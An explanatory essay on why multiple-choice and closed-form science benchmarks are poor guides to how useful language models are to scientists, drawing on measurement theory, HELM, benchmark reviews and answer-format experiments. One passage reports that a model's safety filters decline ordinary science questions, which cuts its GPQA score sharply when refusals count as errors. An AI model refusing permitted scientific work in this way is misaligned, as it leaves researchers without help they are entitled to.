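# Why multiple-choice and closed-form benchmarks are poor guides to the usefulness of language models in science, and what human-centred evaluation offers instead

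## What science question sets measure and what it means for a model to be useful

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to write replies to prompts. Companies and researchers use benchmarks to compare these models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The best-known science benchmarks consist of closed-form questions, which have one accepted answer that software can mark, such as a choice among options, a number or a short phrase.

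*A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 283 benchmarks and describes them as tools for comparing models, finding their weaknesses and guiding their development. But a laboratory head considering a model wants to know whether it will improve the group's research. Critics of closed-form benchmarks say the scores give little guidance on this. Defenders reply that a model must know some science to help with it, and that no other method compares so many models so cheaply.

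### How a closed-form benchmark works

The makers of a benchmark write a question, fix the accepted answer (the key) and, for multiple choice, add wrong options, known as distractors. An invented item might read:

> A 10 µM solution of a dye has an absorbance of 0.50. A sample of the same dye, diluted 20-fold, has an absorbance of 0.20 in the same cuvette. What was the concentration of the undiluted sample?
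>
> A) 4 µM  B) 25 µM  C) 80 µM  D) 500 µM

Absorbance is proportional to concentration, so the diluted sample is at 4 µM and the original was at 80 µM. The correct answer is C. Each wrong option is the result of a likely mistake. A comes from ignoring the dilution, D from inverting the ratio of the two readings, and B from doing both. Other experts then try the question, and its writers fix or discard it if the experts disagree about the answer.

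To run the benchmark, software sends the item to a model with an instruction about the form of the reply. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, publishes its full procedure in *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Its prompt for multiple-choice sets requires a last line such as "Answer: A". A script finds the last such line in the reply, in case the model corrected itself, and awards one point if the letter matches the key. Faulty working before that line would not lower the mark, and a blind guess would earn the point one time in four. The final score is the percentage of questions the model gets right at the first attempt, averaged over any repeat runs.

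Marking is harder without the four options. If the answer key says "80 µM", a reply of "0.08 mM" is correct but does not match the string. Testers therefore often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, with or without a reference answer or a rubric (a list of criteria written by experts). For closed-form questions, the judge only has to decide whether the final answer is equivalent to the key. It has more discretion with longer answers, where Ni and colleagues warn of circularity because a judge may give higher marks to text that resembles its own.

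Closed-form questions became the standard because they are cheap to mark, two testers who follow the same procedure get nearly the same result, and anyone can repeat the test on the next model. The Decoder, a technology news site, put the cost of running one expensive model through a set of about 2,500 questions at about $2,174, or roughly a dollar a question. The alternative is for an expert to work through a real research problem with a model while a proctor supervises. *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025), a methodology from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, puts the time needed for each attempt at about 4 to 12 hours.

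Writing the questions takes the most work in building a question set. The Argonne team held hackathons with 140 domain experts, and at the time of its paper had reviewed 317 questions and accepted 254.

### The main question sets

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, introduced MMLU to measure how much useful knowledge models extract from their training text. The benchmark covers 57 subjects in the humanities, social sciences and hard sciences, with at least 100 test questions in each. Each question has four options, and *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) notes that the questions come from online practice material for exams such as the US medical licensing exam. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert-level accuracy at 89.8%.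 A later version, MMLU-Pro, has ten options per question.

ScienceQA, from 2022, contains multiple-choice questions from school science, many with a picture. It includes written explanations with the answers so that researchers could also study how models explain their choices.

GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, contains 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote them to be "Google-proof", meaning that a clever non-expert with a search engine should still fail. Rein and colleagues built the set to study how people can oversee a system whose answers they cannot easily check. Its Diamond subset holds the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. *SuperGPQA* (2025) extended the approach to 285 graduate disciplines.

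LAB-Bench, which the AI-for-biology organisation FutureHouse released in 2024, comes closest to laboratory work. Its multiple-choice questions cover practical tasks such as reading figures, finding facts in papers and databases, and planning how to clone DNA.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI made Humanity's Last Exam. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, competed for a prize pool of $500,000. Software first tested each question on several leading models, and only questions the models failed went on to human review. About 13,000 questions out of more than 70,000 attempts reached that stage, and 2,500 make up the public set. About 24% are multiple choice with five or more options, and the rest require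 an exact short answer. The rules excluded open-ended questions. The makers intended the set as a common reference point for scientists and policymakers after MMLU had become too easy for models, but they add that a high score "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities".

### Scores in late 2026

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. MMLU has been saturated for some time, with leading models scoring above 90%, and Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro from its overall index in January 2026.

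Scores on GPQA Diamond are now also close to the maximum. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* listed two settings of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first, with 96.3% and 96.1%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash with 95.3%. The same page gives 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. The set has only 198 questions, so one percentage point is about two questions, and a score near 96% has a sampling error of about 1.4 points. The order of the top three results therefore means very little. Artificial Analysis dropped the set from its index in September 2026.

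When Humanity's Last Exam launched, the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored about 8%. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reported that the record had reached 48.4% by February 2026. The product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* now lists scores of 74.2% for that model and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra, both with tools. The exam is not saturated and still separates the leading models, although wrong answer keys leave its practical ceiling uncertain. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced it with HLE-Diamond, which its *AI Model Evaluations* page describes as a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. ScienceQA, SuperGPQA and LAB-Bench appear neither on that page nor in Anthropic's table for its newest model.

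Choices about marking can affect a score more than differences between models do. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safety filters that decline some science questions, and an older model can then answer in its place. The testing company Vals AI gave this combination 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. With the refusals counted as errors, the score was 55.56%. Both figures are valid, but the lower one applies to a chemist who meets the filter without a fallback.

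Testers have begun to move away from multiple-choice questions. The index that Artificial Analysis published in November 2026 combines nine evaluations and lists none of them as multiple choice. The largest part of its science component is a set of 70 research workflows that a model carries out at a computer terminal. The index still includes closed-form questions, in HLE-Diamond and in a set of physics problems whose answers are numbers, formulas or short programs.

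### Usefulness as a gain over working without the model

A model is useful to the extent that a scientist does a piece of research better, faster or more reliably with it than without it. For a model *m*, a scientist *s* and a task *t*, this is a difference:

usefulness(*m*, *s*, *t*) = result of *s* on *t* with *m* − result of *s* on *t* without *m*

Uplift is the average difference in results between people who have a model and comparable people who do not. The result may be the quality of an analysis, the number of errors or the hours taken. Scientists without the model still have colleagues, search engines and ordinary software. When a model carries out a whole task alone, the comparison is between delegating the task and doing it oneself, and the time spent giving instructions and checking the work counts against the model.

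A benchmark score depends only on the model and the test conditions, but usefulness also depends on the person and the task. A doctoral student who can solve the dye problem in a minute gains almost nothing from a model that solves it every time. The same student might gain a lot from a model that makes more arithmetic mistakes but whose answer includes the fact that the dye clumps together at high concentration, so absorbance is no longer proportional to concentration. A model can also leave its user worse off, for example when a plausible wrong answer leads them to waste an afternoon in the laboratory.

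### Three meanings of "predict"

People who say that benchmark scores do or do not predict usefulness may have any of three claims in mind.

- **Level:** from a model's score one can work out how much it will help. A laboratory needs this to decide whether a model is worth its price.
- **Ranking:** of two models, the one with the higher score helps more. This matters to someone who has already decided to use a model and has to pick one.
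- **Trend:** as scores rise over the years, help rises too. Forecasters and funding bodies rely on this.

Invented figures for four models and two research groups show how the claims come apart.

| Model | Year | Benchmark score | Hours saved per week, chemistry group | Hours saved per week, ecology group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 50% | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2024 | 58% | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 2026 | 90% | 7 | 1 |
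| D | 2026 | 94% | 5 | 2 |

The benchmark passes the trend test in both groups, since the 2026 models score higher and save more time than the 2024 models. It fails the level test because a score of 94% corresponds to five hours saved in chemistry but only two in ecology, and a reader could not tell this from the score. It ranks the models correctly for the ecologists but not for the chemists, who would have been better served each year by the model with the lower score. Across all four models, the chemists' figures still show a strong correlation between score and hours saved, but this comes from the gap between the old and new models, so it would not help a chemist in 2026 choose between C and D.

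A benchmark can also rank models correctly but get the trend wrong. If every developer trained its 2026 models on questions much like those in the benchmark, all scores might rise by thirty points while the hours saved did not change, and the benchmark could still rank each year's models correctly. Evidence for one of the three claims is therefore weak evidence for the others. Saturation mainly affects ranking, since a benchmark on which the best models tie cannot help anyone choose among them.

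### What a question set leaves out

Cappello and colleagues divide research into seven tasks: formulating a question, making preliminary experiments or observations, searching the literature, generating hypotheses, designing tests of them, analysing the results and writing a report. They judge that multiple-choice questions can test skills in three of these: formulating a question, generating hypotheses and analysing results. Even these are tested only in part, because a model that picks the best of four hypotheses has not had to think of one, and the question's writer has already decided that the problem is worth posing and can be solved with the information given.

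LAB-Bench narrows the gap for literature and protocols, but it also gives the model a set of answers to choose from. No closed-form item requires a model to run a laboratory experiment, or to notice that a result is too good to be true and trace the fault. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) calls GPQA, ScienceQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam largely "decontextualized", and compares a perfect score to straight A's in coursework, which do not guarantee a great researcher. The comparison is fair, though it leaves open how well grades predict research ability. Construct validity concerns whether a score supports the claims people make about the ability behind it, and the answer may differ for the claims that a model "knows graduate chemistry" and that it "helps chemists".

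### What makes an evaluation human-centred

An evaluation is human-centred if its tasks, criteria or outcomes come from the people who use the system. Expert participation alone is not enough. Experts wrote every question in Humanity's Last Exam, but they wrote them so that models would answer wrongly, and nobody needed the answers for their work.

Specialists in atomic layer deposition, a method of coating surfaces one layer of atoms at a time, wrote a benchmark of 70 open questions about the technique and rated ChatGPT 4o's answers for quality, specificity, relevance and accuracy. The answers were mostly correct, but the model struggled with the harder and more specific questions. Angel Yanguas-Gil, one of the specialists, explains in the American Institute of Physics article *Evaluating generative AI for research using an open-ended benchmark* (2025) that conventional benchmarks capture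 accuracy but miss the relevance and usefulness of a response.

Cappello and colleagues take their tasks from research in progress. In their "lab-style" experiments, a scientist works on a real problem with a model while a proctor guides the session. Their "field-style" experiments use automatic analysis of thousands of prompts and replies from researchers' routine work. The proctored sessions give detailed evidence about where a model fails, but they take a lot of experts' time. Automatic analysis covers far more people but loses much of that detail. Neither design by itself includes a comparable scientist working without the model, which is the comparison needed to measure usefulness as defined above.

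## Arguments from measurement theory and holistic evaluation

Psychologists argued about what test scores mean long before anyone tested a language model, and critics of AI benchmarks have borrowed their concepts. The central one, construct validity, comes from Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Cronbach and Meehl had sat on an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 to determine what research should be done before a test is published.

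### Construct validity

Some tests need no theory behind them. A block-manipulation test is worth giving to workers if scores correlate with their later output, even though the employer may not care about the skill itself. Cronbach and Meehl call this predictive validity. To establish it, the tester gives the test, later measures the outcome of interest (the criterion) in the same people, and computes the correlation.

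Other tests aim to measure a construct, an attribute such as anxiety that nobody can observe directly and for which no single criterion is good enough. Suppose scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. This correlation is enough to show that the scores predict sweating, but not that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because it might instead measure academic ambition. To support the claim about anxiety, researchers would have to show that the scores also rise with fellow students' ratings of tenseness and with an established anxiety scale, and that they are unrelated to social class or career plans.

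Cronbach and Meehl call the web of expected relations a nomological network. They treat construct validity as a property of how a test's scores are interpreted, rather than of the test itself. An interpretation is valid to the degree that the scores behave as the network predicts, so they insist that a researcher should estimate how much of the variation in scores the construct explains.

### Five kinds of validity applied to one claim

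The claim "this model scores 90% on graduate science questions, so it will help a chemist" contains two inferences, one from the score to a command of graduate science and one from that command to help with research. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats several narrower kinds of validity as aspects of construct validity. Five of them matter here, and each requires different evidence.

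Content validity is the degree to which a test's items cover everything important in the ability being tested. To establish it, the tester defines the full set of possible items and samples from it systematically. GPQA is a reasonable sample of hard exam questions in three sciences, but not of the questions a chemist might ask in a working week, such as why a reaction gave half the expected yield or whether a published procedure leaves out a step. An average can also hide a weakness in the subject that matters. On a set with equal numbers of questions in biology, physics and chemistry, a model that scores 100% in biology and physics but 70% in chemistry averages 90%.

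A score has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same ability, preferably ones that use a different method. For the 90% score to have convergent validity, the model should also do well when it is given the chemistry questions without answer options, or when chemists question it at length on one topic. If its marks fall sharply, part of the 90% came from the multiple-choice format.

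Discriminant validity requires that scores do not simply track some other ability. Cronbach and Meehl quantify this with the square of a correlation, which is the share of variation that two measures have in common. If a test of creativity, defined as independent of knowledge, correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% of the reliable variation in its scores is unrelated to creativity. If models' scores on a chemistry set correlated at 0.90 with their scores on a law set, the two sets would share 81% of their variation, and the chemistry set would mostly measure something broader than chemistry. That would weaken the claim that the model knows chemistry, but it would weaken the claim that the model will help a chemist less, since a broad ability may be what makes a model helpful.

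The claim that a model "will help" a chemist depends on predictive validity, which here means that benchmark scores correlate with how much better chemists work with a model than without it. One model's score of 90% cannot establish that correlation, however many questions the benchmark contains. Researchers would need several models with known scores, and chemists who do comparable work with and without each model.

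The last kind, ecological validity, is how closely a test resembles real use. Liao and Xiao (2023), in *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, take three dimensions of it from the psychologist Mark Schmuckler: the context, the materials and the response that the tester measures. Exam questions differ from laboratory use on all three. A chemist works with a model over many messages, with instruments and colleagues at hand. The materials are the chemist's prompts, which are often incomplete and sometimes rest on a mistaken assumption. The response that matters is what the chemist decides to do next, but the benchmark records a letter or a number.

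A test can have one kind of validity without another. The block test predicts what the employer cares about, although nobody in the factory stacks blocks. The artificiality of exam questions therefore removes one reason to believe the claim about the chemist but does not refute it, because the correlation may still exist.

Cronbach and Meehl argue that a test remains a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork along with their scores, but is a poor measure if coaching raises only the scores. Training a model on exam-style questions is a form of coaching, so when its score rises from 70% to 90%, evaluators should check whether it has also become more helpful to chemists.

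### Benchmarks that claim to be general

Writers on AI evaluation often cite four works from 2021 to 2023 together, but the works differ on what is wrong with benchmarks and what to do about it. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) object to using any dataset to measure general ability. Their title comes from a children's book about a museum that claims to hold everything in the world, with arbitrary rooms such as a carrot room and a "Tall Hall".

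They compare the museum with two influential benchmarks: ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks. GLUE's makers informally surveyed colleagues, gathered 30 proposals, and filtered them mainly on practical grounds such as licences and file formats. The result reflects what some researchers found interesting at the time, and no theory of language connects it to "general language understanding". In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India.

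Their most relevant example for science comes from the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff. Researchers had competed for years to build the best classifier for standard datasets of irises and mushrooms, but Wagstaff saw no sign that botany or mycology had benefited. Wagstaff also pointed out that the same accuracy score can mean different things in different tasks. An accuracy of 80% may be enough for a botanist sorting irises, but someone who plans to eat the mushrooms needs 99% or more. A chemist could likewise tolerate a 10% error rate in suggestions of papers to read, but not in advice on which wastes can safely go in the same container.

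Raji and colleagues object to the claim that benchmarks measure general ability, and they do not think a larger benchmark would solve the problem. They accept benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks. For broader questions they recommend other methods, including audits, error analysis, and ablation (removing parts of a system to see what each contributes). None of these requires observing people as they use the system. Their critique is a reason not to interpret a score of 90% as "good at science", but it does not show that user studies are the remedy. It is also weaker against question sets whose makers make only modest claims about what they measure.

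### The case for better benchmarks

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, also call the evaluation of language understanding broken, but they want to repair the benchmarks. They say a benchmark should be a valid test of its task, have reliable answer keys, contain enough questions to detect real differences between models, and discourage harmful social bias. They know of no simple test for validity, and add that nobody can prove in general that a particular dataset measures an abstract skill.

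Bowman and Dahl's requirement that a benchmark have enough questions to detect small improvements is hard to meet for the best models. A few thousand questions are enough to detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 81%. A rise from 98% to 98.1% also removes one in twenty of the remaining errors, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many questions. They estimate that even for a simple language task, 500,000 items with ten annotators each would cost over $1 million at $15 an hour. Graduate-level science questions cost far more. The prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam came to about $200 per public question, and at that rate half a million questions would cost $100 million.

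They also reject a popular way of making benchmarks harder, which is to keep only the items that current models get wrong. This filter removes items that test skills the models already have, even when the task needs those skills. It can also favour a new model that makes different mistakes but no fewer, because it excludes items that the old models got right and the new one would get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam used this kind of filter, so the low scores at its launch partly reflected how its makers chose the questions and were a poor estimate of how much expert science the models could do.

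Bowman and Dahl's aim is narrower than usefulness. They would expect a clear improvement on a benchmark that fully met their validity requirement to carry over to any other valid test of the same task in the same domain. By this standard, results on a perfect graduate chemistry exam would predict results on other graduate chemistry exams, but showing that they also predict performance in a chemist's work would require separate evidence.

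### What HELM repaired

A third response was to measure more things under the same conditions. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) noted that developers tested their models on different datasets. Before HELM, the average model had been tested on only 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios, and some prominent models had none in common. Liang and colleagues tested 30 models from 12 organisations and raised the average to 96.0%.

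A scenario in HELM combines a task, a domain and a language, such as summarising news in English. HELM has 16 core scenarios and seven metrics: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. It measures 98 of the 112 possible pairs of scenario and metric. Another 26 scenarios test particular skills and risks, such as reasoning or copying copyrighted text. The project published every prompt and reply, along with a list of what it did not cover.

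One of the two metrics that would matter to a scientist is calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct, so a chemist using it knows which answers to check first. Calibration has to be measured separately from accuracy because the two don't always improve together. Higher accuracy went with worse calibration on HellaSwag, where a model picks the likely continuation of an everyday description, but with better calibration on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

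Robustness is a model's worst-case accuracy when testers make small changes to the input, such as adding typing errors. Accurate models were usually robust too, with some large exceptions. A model from Microsoft and Nvidia had the third-best accuracy on questions about stories, 72.6%, but fell to 38.9% after such changes. Liang and colleagues also found that details of the prompt could move one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30% to 80%. These figures describe models from 2022, but any single accuracy score can hide this sensitivity to small changes in the input or prompt.

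HELM evaluates models without involving users. Liang and colleagues describe its core tasks as user-facing, but nobody carries out a task with a model, and HELM has no comparison with people working without one. Its typing errors can simulate a chemist in a hurry, but it doesn't test whether a model would point out that a chemist had asked the wrong question. HELM also uses the same simple, generic prompts for all models, because it evaluates models rather than products built from them. This makes the comparison fair, but it excludes the search tools, instructions and interface that a laboratory would use with the model.

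The project later grew into a general testing framework. The documentation for *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), lists MMLU-Pro and GPQA among its benchmarks and covers models that handle images as well as text. It also refers to a "Maintenance Mode Policy", which in software usually means repairs without major new features. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) extended the approach to Arabic, with tests that include a translated version of MMLU, and again published all requests and responses. These additions cover more languages and models but still rely on fixed question sets.

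### The gap between tests and use

Liao and Xiao want evaluation to measure the "socio-technical gap" and help narrow it. The term comes from Mark Ackerman, a researcher in human-computer interaction, who used it for the difference between what people need in a particular setting and what a technical system can do. Ackerman thought the gap inevitable because human activity is flexible and nuanced, while software needs fixed definitions.

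They judge a method by two properties. Context realism is how closely the test matches the way people will use the model. Human requirement realism is how closely the measurements match what those people need. The table applies their classification to an invented case, a model that summarises papers for chemists planning a synthesis.

| Method | Example | Context realism | Human requirement realism |
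|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | Software compares each summary with the paper's abstract | Low | Low |
| Benchmark for a stated use | Software scores summaries of synthesis papers on several qualities | Higher | Higher, if chemists need those qualities |
| Generic human ratings | Raters score fluency and consistency | Low | Higher |
| Ratings in context | Chemists rate summaries with a described synthesis in mind | Higher | Higher |
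| Simulated use | A program plays the chemist and asks follow-up questions | Depends on the simulation | Depends on the simulation |
| Controlled study | Chemists plan a set synthesis with the summaries | High | High |
| Field study | Chemists use the summaries in their own projects | Highest | High, and can reveal unexpected needs |

Liao and Xiao praise Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) because its scenarios show where a result applies and its metrics go beyond accuracy. But they object that the scenarios come from tasks that language-processing researchers already studied, and they argue that the metrics should be based on what users need. They also doubt that reporting every metric for every use helps anyone choose a model. A chemist who wants a synthesis plan, for example, may care a great deal about calibration and very little about speed.

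Studies with real users cost the most, and Liao and Xiao do not always require them. They consider a cheap test acceptable for an early academic paper on a new algorithm, but irresponsible as the only test for an organisation that releases a model widely. Their main proposal is to validate "from the downstream up". Researchers would first study people at work to learn what they need, then design cheaper ratings and automatic metrics and check them against the results of the user studies. On this view, a question set can legitimately replace a user study once someone has shown that the two agree.

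Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later extended the idea beyond testing in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. They argue that users and other affected people should take part at every stage, from the choice of training data to deployment. Those affected include people who never use the system, such as the patients of a doctor who uses a model to write notes. A study of astronomers who used a deployed research assistant also builds on these critiques.

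### A review of 445 benchmarks

The critiques rest largely on selected examples, but Bean and colleagues checked how common the faults are. They collected 46,114 articles from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for machine learning and 2020 to 2024 for language processing. A keyword search for benchmarks and language models reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened them down to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445. For each article, they answered a fixed list of questions about how it defined the ability being tested, chose the tasks, scored the answers and supported its claims.

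| Design choice | Used at least partly | Used exclusively |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 40.0% | 18.5% |
| Short free response | 38.5% | 13.2% |
| Longer free response | 46.4% | 17.8% |
| Exact matching to a key | 81.3% | 40.7% |
| LLM judge | 17.1% | 3.1% |
| Human ratings | 13.0% | 1.8% |

Free response is slightly more common than multiple choice, which is therefore less dominant than its critics sometimes suggest. Exact matching is much more widespread, and a benchmark that drops the four options can still accept only one answer.

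Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a request in ordinary language, while 36.9% used exam-style questions or similar "representative" tasks. About a fifth of the articles did not define the ability they set out to measure, and 47.8% of those that did used a contested definition.

Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and for some the evidence was only the authors' suggestion that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Without these, a reader cannot tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance.

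The percentages are less exact than they look. Only 46 articles had two reviewers, and agreement between reviewers was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review also misses benchmarks that companies released without peer review and those in specialist journals, and it ends before the publication of Humanity's Last Exam. It describes how researchers build benchmarks but does not measure how far the resulting scores mislead people.

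Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark makers:

1. Define the ability precisely, say what the definition excludes, and measure its parts separately.
2. Control for other skills that affect the score, such as following a strict answer format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task. An exam written for pupils without calculators has convenient numbers, so it does not predict how a model handles awkward ones.
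4. Explain the limitations of any reused dataset and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. Test for contamination, the presence of test questions in training data, and keep some questions private.
6. Report sample sizes and uncertainty, and use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Study the errors to see whether they come from the target ability or from something else.
8. Justify each step from the ability to the task, the metric and the final claim, with reference to real applications.

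They apply the list to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and judge the benchmark generally valid as a measure of school mathematics but less clearly valid as a measure of "logical reasoning", the broader ability that some readers infer from it. The same distinction applies to a graduate chemistry exam. Following all eight recommendations would make the exam a better measure of chemistry, but its makers could do so without ever observing a chemist use a model.

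### The argument about science, premise by premise

None of these works tests whether benchmark scores predict how much a model will help a scientist. They can still support an argument that closed-form scores are poor guides to usefulness in research. The argument has five premises, and theory alone can establish only part of it.

*Research needs abilities that closed-form questions do not test.* Much of this can be checked by reading the questions, which do not test, for example, whether a model can choose a problem. A defender can reply that scientists may not want a model to choose their problems. If scientists mostly ask for facts, calculations and short pieces of code, the questions cover their actual use fairly well. Only records of what scientists ask can show how much of that use the questions leave out.

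*Good performance on the tested abilities is a weak sign of good performance on the others.* Without this premise, the first one proves little, because a test can predict things it does not contain, as the block test does. The strongest objection is that models may have a general ability that raises results on exams and research tasks alike. Researchers examine this possibility with factor models of benchmark scores, and how strongly the abilities correlate across models is an empirical question. Liao and Xiao answer a related objection, that benchmarks could work like standardised tests for people. They point out that educational researchers validate such tests by how well they predict later success. The comparison with people is also risky, because a chemistry student usually learns laboratory habits along with the facts, whereas a model trained on text may learn only the facts.

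*How much a model helps depends on the person and the task as well as the model.* Few defenders would deny this, but they can say that it does not matter for choosing a model if the same one is best for everybody. A simple decomposition shows what is at stake. For a model *m* and a group of users *g*,

usefulness(*m*, *g*) = overall mean + effect of *m* + effect of *g* + interaction of *m* and *g*

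In the invented figures for 2026, chemists saved 7 hours a week with model C and 5 with model D, and ecologists saved 1 and 2. The overall mean is 3.75 hours. Model C's average is 0.25 hours above that mean and model D's is 0.25 below, while the chemists' average is 2.25 above and the ecologists' is 2.25 below. Adding the effects of model and group to the mean predicts 6.25 hours for chemists with model C. They saved 0.75 hours more than that, and this difference is the interaction. A single score per model can capture at most the effect of the model. Here the interaction is three times as large as that effect, so no single ranking suits both groups. If real interactions are small, one ranking could suit every laboratory. Researchers would have to give several models to several kinds of scientist to find out.

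*By training on exam-style questions, developers can raise scores without making their models more useful.* Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on new problems similar to those in GSM8K, which they take as a likely sign of contamination. Benchmarks have nevertheless driven progress. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist profiled in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), has studied why, and considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable. ImageNet, for example, drew criticism from Raji and colleagues, but in 2012 it also revealed the strength of the neural networks behind modern AI. This history supports benchmarks as guides for researchers comparing methods, but it does not establish that each rise in a score makes a model more helpful. Establishing that would require measuring users' gains over several generations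 of models.

The practical case for human-centred evaluation depends on the premise that some other form of evaluation can predict usefulness better than benchmarks do, with acceptable time and expense. Otherwise, benchmarks may be poor guides and still be the best available. User studies are slow, and a model may be out of date before the results appear. Liao and Xiao themselves accept that more realistic evaluations can be less controlled and less general, so a trial with twenty chemists and one model may reveal little about biologists or the next model. A fair comparison would evaluate the same models with a benchmark and a small user study, then check which better predicts how much other scientists gain from them.

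## Experiments on question format and audits of answer keys

Researchers can test whether a score of 90% reflects a command of graduate science without involving chemists. Some keep the questions the same, change how the model has to answer, and see whether the score moves. Others look for test questions in the training data or check the answer keys for errors.

### Choosing an answer and producing one

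Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, distinguish three tasks that people tend to confuse. In generation, a model receives only a question and must write a correct answer. In discrimination, it receives the question, one correct answer and several wrong ones, and must pick the correct one. In verification, it sees a single proposed answer and must decide whether it is right.

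A perfect verifier could pass any multiple-choice test by checking each option, but a perfect discriminator could not do a verifier's job, because it relies on a guarantee that one of the options is right. Scientists rarely have a set of options to offer when they question a model, and the guarantee helps the model in ways that have little to do with solving the problem. In the dye problem, a model can rule out 4 µM by working out only that the undiluted sample must be stronger than the 10 µM reference. A model that makes an arithmetic error and gets 70 µM can still choose 80 µM because it is the nearest option.

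### Correcting for guesses

Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses blindly among four options on the rest. The guesses add a quarter of 60%, or 15 points, so it scores 55%. With ten options it would score 46%. Testers can undo the effect of blind guessing with a standard formula, in which *p* is the score and *k* the number of options:

corrected score = (*p* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

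For a score of 55% with four options, this gives (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.40, which is the correct share of questions the model can answer without guessing. But the formula assumes that the model either can identify the answer or guesses at random among all four options. If the same model can also rule out two options on half of the remaining questions, its score rises to 62.5% and the corrected score to 50%, ten points too high.

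Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, measured how much inflation remains after the correction. They gave models 670 calculation problems in atmospheric science, first with four options to choose from and then with no options, so that the model had to write a short program to compute the answer. To rule out near misses as the explanation for the gap, they also regraded the computed answers, accepting anything within 20% of the key.

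| Model | Choosing an option | Choosing, corrected for guessing | Computing, within 20% | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 92.7% | 61.9% | 30.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 84.1% | 45.8% | 38.3 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 53.0% | 20.5 points |

Some of the gap came from bad answer keys. The 670 problems were variations on 67 templates, and Ran and colleagues found faults in 19 of the templates. Without those 19, the gap ranged from 12 to 27 points across all the models they compared. The replies show one source of this remaining gap. When a model's program gave a badly wrong value, the model often gave the same value in its multiple-choice reply and then chose the closest option, sometimes after remarking that its value was not on the list.

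Having to write a program makes the task harder, which explains part of the difference for weak models. It cannot explain much of the difference for strong models, whose scores on Ran and colleagues' own problems differed by at most about three points between writing programs and reasoning in prose.

### Answering without seeing the question

Chandak and colleagues tested directly whether a model can identify the correct answer from the options alone. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it the same way on items it had not trained on. The last column below applies the guessing formula to their results.

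| Benchmark | Options | Chance | Score without the question | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 10% | 51% | 46% |

MMLU-Pro has more options per question than MMLU, so blind guessing succeeds less often, but models can more easily pick the correct answer from the options alone, without seeing the question. Chandak and colleagues suspect this is because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra options, and its text may differ in style from the original correct answers.

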